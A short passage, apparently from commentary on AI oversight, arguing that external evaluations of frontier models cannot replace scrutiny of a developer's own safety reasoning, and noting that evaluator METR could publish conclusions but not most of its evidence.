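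But that kind of investigation can't replace a review of the company's own reasoning. If Google releases a model because its experts believe it is too weak to help a hacker, somebody still has to ask those experts why they believe it. Both kinds of work also face the problem METR had in November, when it could publish its conclusions but not most of the evidence behind them.
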